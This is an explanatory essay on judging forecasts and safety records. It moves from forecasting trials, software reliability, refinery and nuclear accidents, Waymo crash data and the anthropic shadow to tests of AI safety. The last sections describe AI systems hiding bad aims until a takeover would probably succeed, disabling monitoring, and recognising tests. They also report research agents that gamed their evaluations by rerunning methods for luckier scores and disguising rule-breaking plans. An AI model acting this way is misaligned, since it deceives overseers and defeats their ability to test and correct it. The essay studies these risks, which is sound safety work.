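A forecast of extinction is about what will happen, but a decision-maker also needs to know what difference an action would make. A forecaster could correctly predict that a country will stay at peace for ten years without knowing whether a particular treaty would help. Randomised trials make it possible to score forecasts of an action's effects.

David Bernard and Philipp Schoenegger used trials to test whether people can predict long-run effects. Bernard set out the plan in *I will pay 30 superforecasters to make forecasts of long-run treatment effects*, a proposal on the funding website Manifund. He chose seven trials already under way. Forecasters could see only early results, typically from about two years after a trial began, and Bernard would soon receive the results from five to ten years after the start. He could therefore score long-range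 forecasts without waiting years.

Bernard and Schoenegger collected 25,980 forecasts of short-run and long-run effects from 511 people. Experienced forecasters and academics were more accurate than lay people. The study is the closest direct test of how well people can use judgement to predict a later outcome from a proxy. The surrogate index makes the same kind of prediction with a formula, using older records.

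That result favours carry-over, since knowledge or practice gained elsewhere evidently helped people predict effects that nobody had yet seen. But someone can forecast better than lay people and still forecast badly. The evidence is also weaker than the number of forecasts suggests, because there were only seven trials. If 500 people predict the effect in one trial, their forecasts are all checked against the same result. And because every long-run outcome in the study was measured, the study cannot show how well people would predict an outcome that no trial has ever recorded.

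Research on shorter trials shows more about where such forecasts go wrong. In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) analysed 53,298 forecasts of results from 100 research projects, 66 of which had reported their findings. The average forecast predicted fairly well which treatments would have larger effects, but forecasters generally overestimated the effects. Academics were slightly more accurate than others, though expertise in the particular field did not help. More confident forecasters were less accurate.

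DellaVigna and Vivalt also found that people who forecast one study well tended to forecast others well, using a much larger set of projects than Bernard and Schoenegger's seven trials. The new studies were still social-science projects with measured results, so this is evidence that skill carries over between studies of that kind.

People do not always make good use of early results. In *Inaccurate forecasting of a randomized controlled trial*, some participants learned that a pilot version of a programme had no effect. Overall, this made no significant difference to their forecasts for the full trial. Only those who did not claim expertise in the subject lowered their expectations. The self-described experts may have had good reasons to think the full programme would work better than the pilot, but forecasts in the study were generally too optimistic.

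### Judging forecasts before anyone knows the answer

Some faults in a long-range forecast can be found before the outcome is known. If the risk of nuclear war is 1% every year, and independent of other years, the chance of at least one war in a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63.4%. Many people raise their estimates too little as the period grows. In Tetlock's data, the nuclear specialists came closest to the correct arithmetic when estimating the risk of proliferation.

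The same check can be applied roughly to the averages in the nuclear-war table. If the rate stays constant, the specialists' 11% risk over 25 years becomes 37% over a century, close to their figure of 40%. The others' 18% becomes 55%, but their figure was 42%. Since someone who puts the annual risk at one in a billion can also be consistent, consistency is a reason to prefer one forecaster to another only if consistent people also tend to start from better estimates.

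*Reciprocal scoring* gives forecasters a score on a question that nobody can settle. The organiser divides skilled forecasters into two groups that cannot communicate, and rewards each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. If that median is 3%, someone who said 4% does better than someone who said 10%. The organiser can pay them as soon as the forecasts are in, and hopes that each person will expect the other group to reason carefully from the evidence, and so will find it best to do the same.

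Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for predicting another group's answer, so it works only if the most predictable answer is also close to the truth. Suppose a forecaster discovers a new way in which an AI system could cause a catastrophe and privately raises her estimate to 10%. If she thinks the other group has missed it and will say 3%, she will score better by saying 3% too. If both groups have missed it, everyone can score very well and still be wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that forecasters who did well at reciprocal scoring also tended to be accurate on short-range questions, but it remains unclear whether the same is true of long-range ones.

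In the 2022 tournament, participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of every kind of catastrophe. This could be because careful reasoners see less danger, or because people with typical opinions find it easier to guess what others think, and we cannot tell which from the scores alone.

Another approach is to look for questions that will resolve soon and whose answers would change people's minds about the distant future. For a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. One group, all domain experts, gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The other, mainly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. Together they searched for "cruxes", questions that would resolve by 2030 and that they expected to change their estimates the most.

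To illustrate how a crux works with invented numbers, suppose the question is whether an AI system will have a certain dangerous ability by 2030.

| | Chance that the ability appears | Risk by 2100 if it does | Risk by 2100 if it doesn't | Risk now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned group | 40% | 26% | 16% | 20% |
| Sceptical group | 10% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.12% |

Each group's current estimate must equal the average of its two later estimates, weighted by how likely it thinks each answer is. For the concerned group, that average is 0.4 × 26% + 0.6 × 16%, or 20%. If the ability appears, both groups will become more worried, but the gap between them will grow from about 20 percentage points to nearly 26. The groups can therefore agree that a question is important and still disagree just as strongly once they know the answer.

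An outsider may learn more from whether the ability appears than either group does. Suppose she starts by thinking each group equally likely to understand the subject, which makes her own estimate of the risk about 10%. The concerned group thought the ability four times as likely to appear as the sceptics did. If it appears, she should think the concerned group 80% likely to be the one that understands the subject, and her estimate rises to about 21%. If it doesn't appear, her estimate falls to about 6.5%.

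Her calculation assumes that the group with the better model of AI up to 2030 also has the better model of what happens afterwards. The 2030 answer can test each group's model up to that year, but not the risks in the two middle columns of the table. A group could correctly predict that the ability would appear and still be wrong about whether it leads to catastrophe.

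## What a record without a catastrophe can show

People who distrust forecasts may prefer to rely on past results. Airlines, refineries and surgeons can all go years without a disaster, and such a record at least concerns the outcome that matters. How much we can learn from it depends on its length and on whether the conditions that produced it will continue.

### The rule of three

Suppose a surgeon has performed an operation 1,000 times without a death. The true death rate could still be above zero. If it is p, the chance of n operations in a row without a death is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that we cannot rule out with 95% confidence, we set this chance equal to 5%:

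$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* credits it to a 1983 paper by the Canadian statistician Hanley and recommends it to every practising surgeon. After 1,000 operations without a death, the limit on the death rate is 0.3%. After 50, it is 6%. For a machine in continuous use, the limit after T hours without a failure is about 3/T failures per hour.

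The rule assumes that the trials are independent and the chance of failure is constant. It gives only an upper limit. A surgeon with 50 successful operations may well have a death rate far below 6%, but we would have to learn that from something else, such as the results of other surgeons who use the same technique.

### Software that must almost never fail

For critical systems on airliners, the usual requirement is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this is not excessive, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. But by the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a system meets the requirement would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about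 342,000 years on a single aircraft.

Testing many copies at once shortens the wait for a failure, but not by enough. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli consider a system that is allowed to fail on only one in a billion ten-hour flights. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure at that rate would still take 114 years on average.

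Engineers can also fix each fault as they find it and extrapolate from the improvement. In one program that Butler and Finelli discuss, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 fixes, but the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Another approach is to have three teams write the program separately and let the versions vote. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, two versions will fail together about three times in ten billion hours. But the teams may make the same mistake, or their versions may all fail on the same difficult inputs. If joint failures happen once in ten million hours, a 100-year test will probably show none, and engineers who assume independence will underestimate the failure rate by a factor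 of more than 300.

Independence is a link assumption here because it connects the failures of single versions, which engineers can observe, to the failure of the whole system. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption by running 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and found far more joint failures than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli note that such experiments can refute the assumption for fairly unreliable programs but can never confirm it for extremely reliable ones.

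Littlewood and Strigini consider how a record without failures should affect someone who starts with no opinion about the failure rate. In their model, after t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of running another t hours without one is t₀/(t₀ + t). A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has a 50% chance of running for another 1,000, but only about a 0.1% chance of running for another million. Someone who starts with good reasons to expect a very low failure rate can be much more confident, but most of that confidence comes from those reasons and very little from the test.

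Littlewood and Strigini apply similar reasoning to the record of a method for developing software. If a method has succeeded in all n of its previous uses, and we had no opinion about it beforehand, the chance that it will succeed next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, that is 92%. Even this figure assumes that the new product is similar to the earlier ones, and they say that nobody has a convincing way to measure how similar two programs are.

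Some complex software is extremely reliable. Telephone switches in the American Bell system reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year, at least until a large outage on 15 January 1990. Engineers learned how reliable the switches were from many copies in everyday use, which was possible because a failed telephone call is rarely a disaster.

Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject almost two decades later in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). Computers had become fast enough to simulate very long periods of testing, so the number of tests was less of an obstacle. The main doubts were now about the quality of the simulation and whether the software that checked the answers was correct. They also denied having set a universal limit on what tests can establish. The limit, they said, depends on the system and on the other evidence about it.

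One response is to avoid needing such reliable software. British guidelines for nuclear power told engineers to assume that safety-critical software would fail at least once in every 10,000 times it was needed. A plant that has to be safer than that also needs a separate safety mechanism.

### Tests that leave out the cause of failure

All these calculations assume that the tests resemble future use. A program that crashes only on 29 February will pass every test run between March and January. Littlewood and Strigini make the same point about operating systems, which can be much more reliable at one site than at another because people use them differently.

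Suppose we think there is a 10% chance that a program has a hidden trigger, meaning a condition that can make it fail. When the trigger is present, a program with this fault fails 5% of the time. A program without the fault never fails. If the trigger is present in every test, a faulty program has only a 0.6% chance (0.95¹⁰⁰) of passing 100 tests in a row. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that the program is faulty after 100 passes is

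$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.0059}{0.1 \times 0.0059 + 0.9} \approx 0.07\%$$

If the tests never include the trigger, a faulty program is certain to pass them all, just as a sound one is. The chance that the program is faulty therefore stays at 10%, however many tests we run.

| Is the trigger present in the tests? | Chance of a fault after 100 passes | Chance of a fault after 1,000 passes |
|---|---|---|
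| In every test | 0.07% | Almost 0 |
| In one test in ten | 6.3% | 0.07% |
| Never | 10% | 10% |
| Equally likely to be in every test or in none | 5.3% | 5.3% |

In the last row, we are unsure whether the tests resemble real use. The first hundred passes nearly halve our estimate, but another 900 barely change it, because almost all the remaining doubt is about the tests. Engineers in this position would learn more by finding out how people will use the program.

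### Minor accidents as signs of major ones

When disasters are too rare to count, companies often count smaller accidents instead. The oil company BP did this at its Texas City refinery, where an explosion on 23 March 2005 killed 15 people and injured 180, according to the US Chemical Safety Board. BP's personal injury rate had been falling before the explosion.

The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), led by James Baker, investigated BP's five American refineries. As Izundu reported in the *Oil & Gas Journal*, the panel concluded that BP had mistaken its falling injury rate for a sign of acceptable process safety, the prevention of fires, explosions and leaks of dangerous substances.

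Personal-injury rates mostly reflect slips, trips and falls. Better boots and handrails prevent these accidents but not pipe corrosion. A company might even lower its injury rate while making an explosion more likely, by moving staff from pipe inspections to fall prevention. BP had more relevant warning signs. According to ISHN, an industrial safety magazine, the panel's report alleged that the company had neglected thinning pipes, carried out equipment tests late or badly, and failed to learn from near misses at all five refineries.

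Nuclear regulators also study minor events, but they choose events that could be the first stages of a serious accident. They call these events accident precursors. Since 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has estimated how likely individual incidents were to lead to damage to a reactor's core. The basic calculation is

$$\text{accident rate} = \text{precursor rate} \times P(\text{remaining safeguards fail} \mid \text{precursor})$$

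Suppose a valve has stuck open ten times in 500 years of reactor operation, and engineers estimate that the remaining safeguards would fail in one in every 1,000 such incidents. The estimated accident rate is 1/50 × 1/1,000, or one accident in 50,000 years of operation. If we knew only that there had been no accident in 500 years, the upper limit from the rule of three would be one accident in 167 years.

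This is a sounder use of minor events than BP's because a stuck valve is part of the accident that engineers worry about, and they can test many of the remaining safeguards separately. In 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, and misleading instrument readings led the operators to cut off emergency cooling water, but they discovered the problem in time. In 1979, much the same thing happened at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators there did not recognise the problem soon enough, and part of the core melted.

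Comparing these two reactors also shows how the calculation can go wrong. The stuck valve produced misleading readings that led operators to turn off a working cooling system. An engineer who treated the valve and the cooling system as independent would have thought they were very unlikely to fail together, which is the same error as assuming that three versions of a program will fail independently.

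Near misses also enter the record only if someone reports them. A rise in reports may mean that a plant has become more dangerous or only that its staff have become more candid. Aviation authorities in the United States try to encourage candour by having NASA, which cannot punish pilots, collect confidential reports. Aviation also has enough accident investigations to show which kinds of incident tend to come before a crash. Where no accident has happened, engineers have to rely on theory to decide whether an incident, such as a stuck valve or an AI system deceiving its testers, is an early stage of a disaster.

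### Driverless cars, injuries and deaths

Deaths in crashes involving driverless cars are rare but can be observed. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the rule of three to them in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Americans had about 1.09 traffic deaths for every 100 million miles they drove. A company would need about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that driverless cars have a death rate no higher than this. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

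Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has almost reached that distance. Waymo's *Safety Impact* page reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Compared with human drivers over the same distance in the same cities, its cars were in 82% fewer crashes that caused any injury and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or a death. The 95% reduction implies about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 58.

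These are the company's own figures, but other evidence supports them. Waymo's own researchers, Kusano and colleagues, published a peer-reviewed study of its first 56.7 million driverless miles. Claims Journal (2026) reports that the study found 79% fewer injury crashes, and eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports 85% fewer suspected serious injuries. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes an insurance study of 25.3 million miles that found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than among drivers in general, and 90% fewer than among drivers of the newest cars.

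Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, have since made their own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). They have submitted it to a journal, but in July it was available only as a preprint. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries, than human drivers. The evidence is therefore strong that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do on the streets where they operate.

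The evidence about deaths is much weaker. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about 0.6 deaths in 56.7 million miles. A driverless fleet with the same death rate would have a 54% chance of covering that distance without any deaths, so the peer-reviewed study covers too few miles to show whether the fleet's death rate is lower. Over 271.3 million miles, human drivers would cause about three deaths, but a fleet with the same rate would have a 42% chance of two or fewer. The national rate also includes motorways and rural roads, so it may be the wrong comparison for city taxis. Waymo's headline figures do not separate deaths from serious injuries.

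To conclude that driverless cars also cause fewer deaths, we have to use injuries as a proxy. One good reason to do so is that the reduction is larger for serious injuries than for all injuries, so we might expect it to be large for deaths too. Another is that Waymo's cars do particularly well at intersections, where eWeek says 27% of fatal crashes happen. Waymo reports 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 404 for human drivers.

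But the proportion of crashes that kill someone may differ for driverless cars. Jacobs, in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, notes that half of the Waymo crashes in the IIHS study happened on streets with speed limits below 25 miles an hour, compared with 8% of crashes involving human drivers. Low speeds make deaths less likely, so the record is weaker evidence that a service on faster roads would be safe. The comparison group also includes drivers who were drunk or tired, and an attentive driver might do considerably better than the average.

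The record may not carry over perfectly between cities either. In the IIHS study, the crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, but Waymo had driven too few miles there for this to mean much. Waymo's more recent figures show 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin, which suggests the early result came from either chance or a problem the company has since fixed.

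A fleet can also fail in ways that individual human drivers cannot, because the same software fault may be present in every car. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that there is no upper limit to the harm it might do. Miles driven with last year's software are therefore evidence about this year's only if we have reason to think the changes did not create such a fault.

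### Records kept by survivors

Human extinction, unlike a death caused by a driverless car, would leave nobody to record it. Cirkovic, Sandberg and Bostrom called the resulting gap in our view of the past the "anthropic shadow".

To see how such a record could mislead us, imagine 1,000 planets with intelligent life. Over a long period, each has a 50% chance of suffering a catastrophe, and intelligent life survives on only one in ten of the planets that do. On average, 500 planets escape the catastrophe and 50 survive it, so 550 still have inhabitants who can study the past. Only 50 of those 550 planets have a catastrophe in their history. If the inhabitants of all 550 pooled their records and took this frequency as the risk, they would estimate it at about 9%, when the true risk was 50%. If nobody could survive such a catastrophe, none of the planets that still had inhabitants would have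 one in its history.

The upward correction that Cirkovic and his co-authors propose is larger for events that we were less likely to survive, such as a very large asteroid impact. If nobody could survive an event, we can learn nothing from its past frequency.

Critics reply that survival is evidence of low risk. The example fixed the risk at 50% on every planet, but people studying their own past do not know the risk. Suppose instead that 500 planets are dangerous, with a 50% chance of extinction every century, and 500 are safe, with a 1% chance. After five centuries, about 16 of the dangerous planets and 475 of the safe ones will still have inhabitants. A survivor who does not know which kind of planet she lives on should therefore put the chance that it is dangerous at about 3%, rather than the initial 50%.

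The philosopher John Leslie described a prisoner who is still alive after a firing squad of fifty expert marksmen has fired at him. The prisoner could not have observed his own death, but it would be strange for him to conclude that his survival needs no explanation. He has good reason to suspect that the marksmen missed on purpose. Thomas also rejects the anthropic shadow.

A defender of the anthropic shadow can answer that this reply depends largely on the mixture of dangerous and safe planets. Suppose instead that every planet in a vast universe has the same unknown risk. Some planets will then have survivors whether the risk is high or low, and all survivors will find that their planet has never suffered an extinction. They can treat this as evidence of low risk only if they think they were more likely to exist in a universe with more survivors, and philosophers disagree about that principle.

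This answer is less convincing for dangers that arose while people were already alive. Someone who feared in 1945 that nuclear weapons would soon cause human extinction had reason to worry less as the years passed without it. Her grandchildren have the same evidence, and it would be odd if they had to ignore it because they were born later. For dangers much older than humanity, we can sometimes use records that do not depend on our survival. The Moon's craters, for example, would show a long history of asteroid impacts even if an asteroid had ended life on Earth.

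Even if we accept survival as evidence, the record since 1945 is short. If we treat each of the 81 years to 2026 as an independent trial, the rule of three excludes only annual risks of extinction from nuclear war above about 3.7%. At that rate, the chance of extinction within a century would be about 98%.

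## What tests of AI safety measures say about catastrophic failure

Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years, but as far as anyone knows, nobody has yet built an AI system that could kill or disempower all of humanity if it tried. We therefore have no record of how such systems behave, which is the gap Clifton and DiGiovanni pointed to. Developers have to rely on tests of weaker systems, in conditions where a failure does limited harm. Researchers have argued for years about whether developers can learn enough from these tests.

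### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known pessimist, argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that developers must get alignment right on the "first critical try". Alignment is the task of giving AI systems aims that do not lead them to harm people. The first critical try comes when someone first runs a system capable enough to kill everyone if its aims are wrong. People can learn from weaker systems before then, but nobody would survive to learn from a failure on the critical try. Yudkowsky thinks people would solve alignment within a hundred years if they could keep trying after failures.

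Yudkowsky gave a fuller version of the argument in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), where "ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence. A safe experiment has to use a system that could not kill everyone if the experiment went wrong. If that system reasons correctly, it will see that an attempt to take over would fail. A more powerful system faces a different choice, so it may not behave as well as its predecessor did. Yudkowsky compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion, when a clever thief would return the ten dollars.

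An example with invented numbers shows how this could make tests uninformative. Suppose a system with the wrong aims values a successful takeover at 1, a failed attempt at 0, and continuing to work as a helpful assistant at 0.4. Attempting a takeover is its best option only if the chance of success is above 40%. Below that, it behaves exactly as a safe system would. Developers could test versions with a 5%, then a 10%, then a 30% chance of success and find nothing wrong with any of them.

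Yudkowsky adds that much smaller changes in conditions have caused carefully engineered projects to fail. NASA lost the Mars Observer, an $813 million probe, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. NASA's engineers knew the relevant laws of physics and had earlier probes to learn from. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve during the 11-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted. Tests on Earth had not reproduced 11 months in zero gravity. Developers understand how AI systems work internally far less well than NASA understood its probe, and they expect a much larger change in conditions.

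A plan to correct mistakes later may fail if a mistake removes the means of correcting it. NASA could repair the software on its Viking 1 lander by radio, but in 1982 an update meant to protect the battery accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so engineers could not send another update to fix the error. Similarly, developers may plan to monitor an AI system and retrain it when it misbehaves, but the plan fails if the system disables the monitoring.

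### What makes a single attempt dangerous

In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024), Joe Carlsmith separates the claim that people will at some point have to rely on a powerful system's motives to avoid disaster from the claim that they cannot learn enough about those motives beforehand. He thinks the first claim alone gives little cause for alarm. Anyone who sips from a new bottle of water is making a critical try, because they could not learn from the mistake if the water contained a deadly poison. We drink anyway because poison is very unlikely. People have also succeeded at very difficult things on the first attempt, such as landing on the Moon, by practising in conditions that were similar enough but less dangerous.

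Carlsmith also asks whether a critical try has to happen. He ties such a try to a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning that AI systems could kill or disempower everyone if they tried. He distinguishes four ways this advantage could arise, some easier to prevent than others.

| How AI systems could take control | How people might prevent it |
|---|---|
| One system acts alone | Keep the rest of the world strong enough to resist any single system |
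| Several systems conspire | Rely less on AI systems to restrain one another, and stop them from communicating in secret |
| Many systems seek power within a short period, without a shared plan | Cutting off communication is not enough, so Carlsmith considers this harder to avoid |
| Many systems seek power over a longer period, without a shared plan | Notice each case and correct it before the next |

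Preventing a single AI system from becoming able to take over may require other powerful systems to oppose it, and those systems might then be able to take over together. Carlsmith therefore expects that some group of AI systems will eventually be able to take over if development continues unabated, though he thinks people should try to prevent any one system from being able to do so alone.

He adds that the change may not happen at a definite moment. Successive systems might have a 1%, then a 10%, then a 50% chance of success, perhaps without anyone knowing which of them was the critical try. Systems with dangerous aims may also not arise from ordinary training. A developer who puts the risk at 10% would be taking an unacceptable gamble, but any reasonable way of proceeding might turn out to have been safe.

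The argument then depends on Carlsmith's second claim, which he says is a core part of the worry. One reason it might be true, he says, is that AI systems could actively work against attempts to discover their motives.

### Learning from earlier systems

Optimists reply that developers will probably see signs of dangerous aims early. In the comments on *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, one reader quotes earlier replies to Yudkowsky by two other AI safety researchers. Paul Christiano expected to learn a lot about alignment from experiments and trial and error, as in other fields of engineering. Sam Marks suggested that AI systems may start trying to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers a chance to catch them and try again.

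In the earlier example, a system with dangerous aims waited until its chance of success was above 40%. To do this, it had to be patient and estimate that chance accurately. A cruder system might reveal its aims while people could still stop it, because it overestimated its chances or pursued a short-term goal without considering the consequences. Another commenter points out that takeover is also a first critical try for the AI system. Its plan might fail for the same reasons that the Mars Observer did.

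Yudkowsky says he never claimed that experiments teach us nothing. Several commenters conclude that both sides expect some lessons to carry over but disagree about whether those lessons will be enough.

Suppose developers build ten generations of systems, and each time there is a 5% chance that the safety measures that worked on the last generation fail on the new one. If they apply the first generation's measures to the tenth without testing along the way, the probability that at least one of the nine changes breaks them is 37%. If they test every generation and repair what they find, they can recover from a failure at any of the first eight changes. The risk is then 5%, because only a failure in the tenth generation, the first that could take over, is irreversible.

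This is the strongest case for gradual learning, but Yudkowsky can dispute the calculation's assumption that the last change is no more likely to break the safety measures than the others were. The system in the takeover example behaves perfectly until its chance of success passes 40%, then changes its behaviour completely, even though its abilities may have grown by the same amount as in every earlier generation. If such systems are common, the last step could have a 50% chance of failure after eight steps with a 5% chance each.

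Developers can gather some evidence about which picture is right. If weaker systems with bad aims usually act on them even when they are unlikely to succeed, the optimists' argument becomes stronger. If such systems mainly misbehave when they seem likely to get away with it, a record without incidents is weaker evidence about how the next generation will behave. Developers could test this by training small systems to have bad aims and varying how likely they are to succeed. They would still have to assume that systems with deliberately planted aims behave like systems that acquired them by accident.

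### Ten failures and one encouraging result

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* that AI agents had found ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong). If AI agents can do much of the work of making other AI systems safe, developers may be able to keep up with more capable systems.

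For each kind of failure, Chen and colleagues ran a team of five agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The agents read earlier research, proposed a training method and used it to train a small model for about 30 minutes. The small models had 2 to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). A separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions. The agents then tried to improve on the best method so far, for up to 48 hours.

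A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap to perfect behaviour that it closed. If a model gave honest answers 40% of the time before training and 70% afterwards, the method closed half of the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmark scores with a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so an agent could not raise its overall score by doing very well on three benchmarks and ignoring the fourth.

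The leading methods also outperformed the original model in all ten cases on a benchmark the agents had never seen. They reduced bad behaviour in nearly all comparisons using Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor invents new situations and scores the worst thing the model does. Their benefits held on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic says the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, whereas human researchers closed 20%.

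That comparison favors the agents, because the human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The results for deception were also particularly good. In comparison runs on sycophancy, teams with the full set of tools closed 23% and 29% of the gap, so "mitigate" here means making a failure less common.

Chen and colleagues then had a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, try to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data, and the version trained on the best set scored 65% for alignment in Petri. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full training, scored 72%. This is better evidence that a less capable system can help improve a more capable one than the results from small models.

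Someone who wants to use these results as evidence about catastrophe still needs several link assumptions.

| What has to be true | Evidence from Chen and colleagues | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Higher scores mean better behaviour in general | Gains on an unseen benchmark and in most Petri audits | How the models behave when nothing resembles a test |
| The methods work on much more capable systems | Gains on larger models and on an early Opus 4.8 | Whether they work on systems that could take over |
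| The gains survive later training | None | The effect of long training on other tasks |
| The ten failures are the ones that would lead to catastrophe | None | Failures that are too new or rare to have a benchmark |

The last assumption can matter more than the size of the improvement. Suppose a system has a 1% risk of causing a catastrophe, and closing 85% of the gap on all ten failures also removes 85% of the risk they cause. If those failures account for 0.6 percentage points of the risk, the total falls to 0.49%. If they account for only 0.1 points, it falls to 0.915%. The same benchmark result could therefore mean that developers have roughly halved the risk or barely reduced it.

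Training can also have harmful side effects. If a method added 0.2 percentage points of risk in some other way, the total in the second case would rise to 1.115%, and the method would have made the system more dangerous despite improving its benchmark scores. Chen and colleagues looked for side effects on three tests of general ability. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten main runs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, but the methods still passed. Because the check used only 200 questions, it could not reliably reject a method unless the score fell by about 11 to 13 points. A model that follows instructions less well is not necessarily more dangerous, but rare and dangerous side effects would be even harder to detect.

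### When a system recognises a test

A model's deception score can improve because the model has become more honest or because it has become better at recognising tests. Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness*. Apollo Research and OpenAI found that signs of it increased from 2% to 20.6% over one experimental training run (*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, September 2025).

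Suppose a model deceives people in 10% of cases when it does not suspect a test and never when it does. If it recognises 2% of tests, developers will measure a deception rate of 9.8%. If it recognises 20.6%, they will measure 7.9% and may think training has reduced deception by almost a fifth. If it recognises 95%, they will measure 0.5%. The rate in real use is 10% in all three cases, provided the model does not mistake real use for a test.

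Later measurements by Knecht and colleagues and in *SayDo* disagree about how much a model's behaviour changes when it suspects it is being tested. Both looked at suspicion that appeared in the model's written reasoning, but a model might also distinguish a test from real use without saying so. Developers who train a model to stop mentioning tests could make the problem harder to see without solving it.

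In their experiments on larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made evaluation awareness more common. This precaution is sensible, but it works only against awareness that their measurements could detect. Developers can also make their tests more realistic. OpenAI says an evaluation is most useful when its tasks resemble those in real deployment and last as long. Tests based on records of actual use give a model fewer clues that nobody will act on its answers.

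The most important case to test is what a system would do if it could take over, and it is also the hardest to test realistically. Developers would have to make the system believe that it could take over. They might fool a weak system with false information, but a highly capable one is more likely to notice the deception. A fully realistic test would have to give the system a real chance to take over, which is the danger developers want to avoid.

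### When the highest score wins

Developers usually try many safety measures and keep the one that performs best, which makes its score misleading even if nobody cheats and no model detects that it is being tested. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a metric becomes less reliable once people use it as a target.

Let X be the true value of a safety measure, N the error in the test, and S = X + N the score. Suppose X and N are independent and both follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Then

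$$E(X \mid S=s)=\frac{s}{2}$$

On average, half of any score above zero comes from luck. If developers test 150 measures of this kind, the best will score about 3.7 on average, but its true value will be only about 1.9. Chen and colleagues make the same point about their comparison with human researchers, where the agents' result was the best of roughly 150, so noise in the tests pushed it upwards.

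In this example, developers should still choose the measure with the highest score, because a higher score always indicates a higher true value. This can fail if the errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extremely large errors are rare but much more common than a bell curve allows. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa et al., 2024) studies such cases, where a very high score can come with almost no true benefit.

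The table compares the bell curve with the Cauchy distribution, which has heavy tails. The true values follow the same bell curve in both cases.

| Score | Expected true value if errors follow a bell curve | Expected true value if errors are heavy-tailed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 50.0 | 0.02 |

A score of 10 requires either an extraordinarily good safety measure or a large error. If large errors are much more common than extraordinary measures, an error is the more likely explanation. Likewise, a teacher who receives a perfect three-hour exam after five minutes would suspect that the pupil had seen the answers, even though good marks are usually a sign of understanding.

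Whether safety tests have heavy-tailed errors is an empirical question. Evaluation awareness could produce such errors, since a model that recognised every test could get a perfect score however badly it behaved elsewhere. So could a flaw in the scoring program. Chen and colleagues found that agents had tried to cheat in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent retested the same method, hoping for a luckier score. Others copied the format of a benchmark or disguised a plan that broke the rules. None of the 39 became a reported result, and only one reached the top three on its leaderboard. However, the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and Chen and colleagues warn that a more determined agent might manipulate the evaluation itself.

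Automated alignment research may select for mistakes that people are bad at noticing. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) points out that reviewers remove the errors they can see, so the errors that remain are mostly ones they can't. Agents based on the same model may also make the same mistakes, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than agreement between independent researchers.

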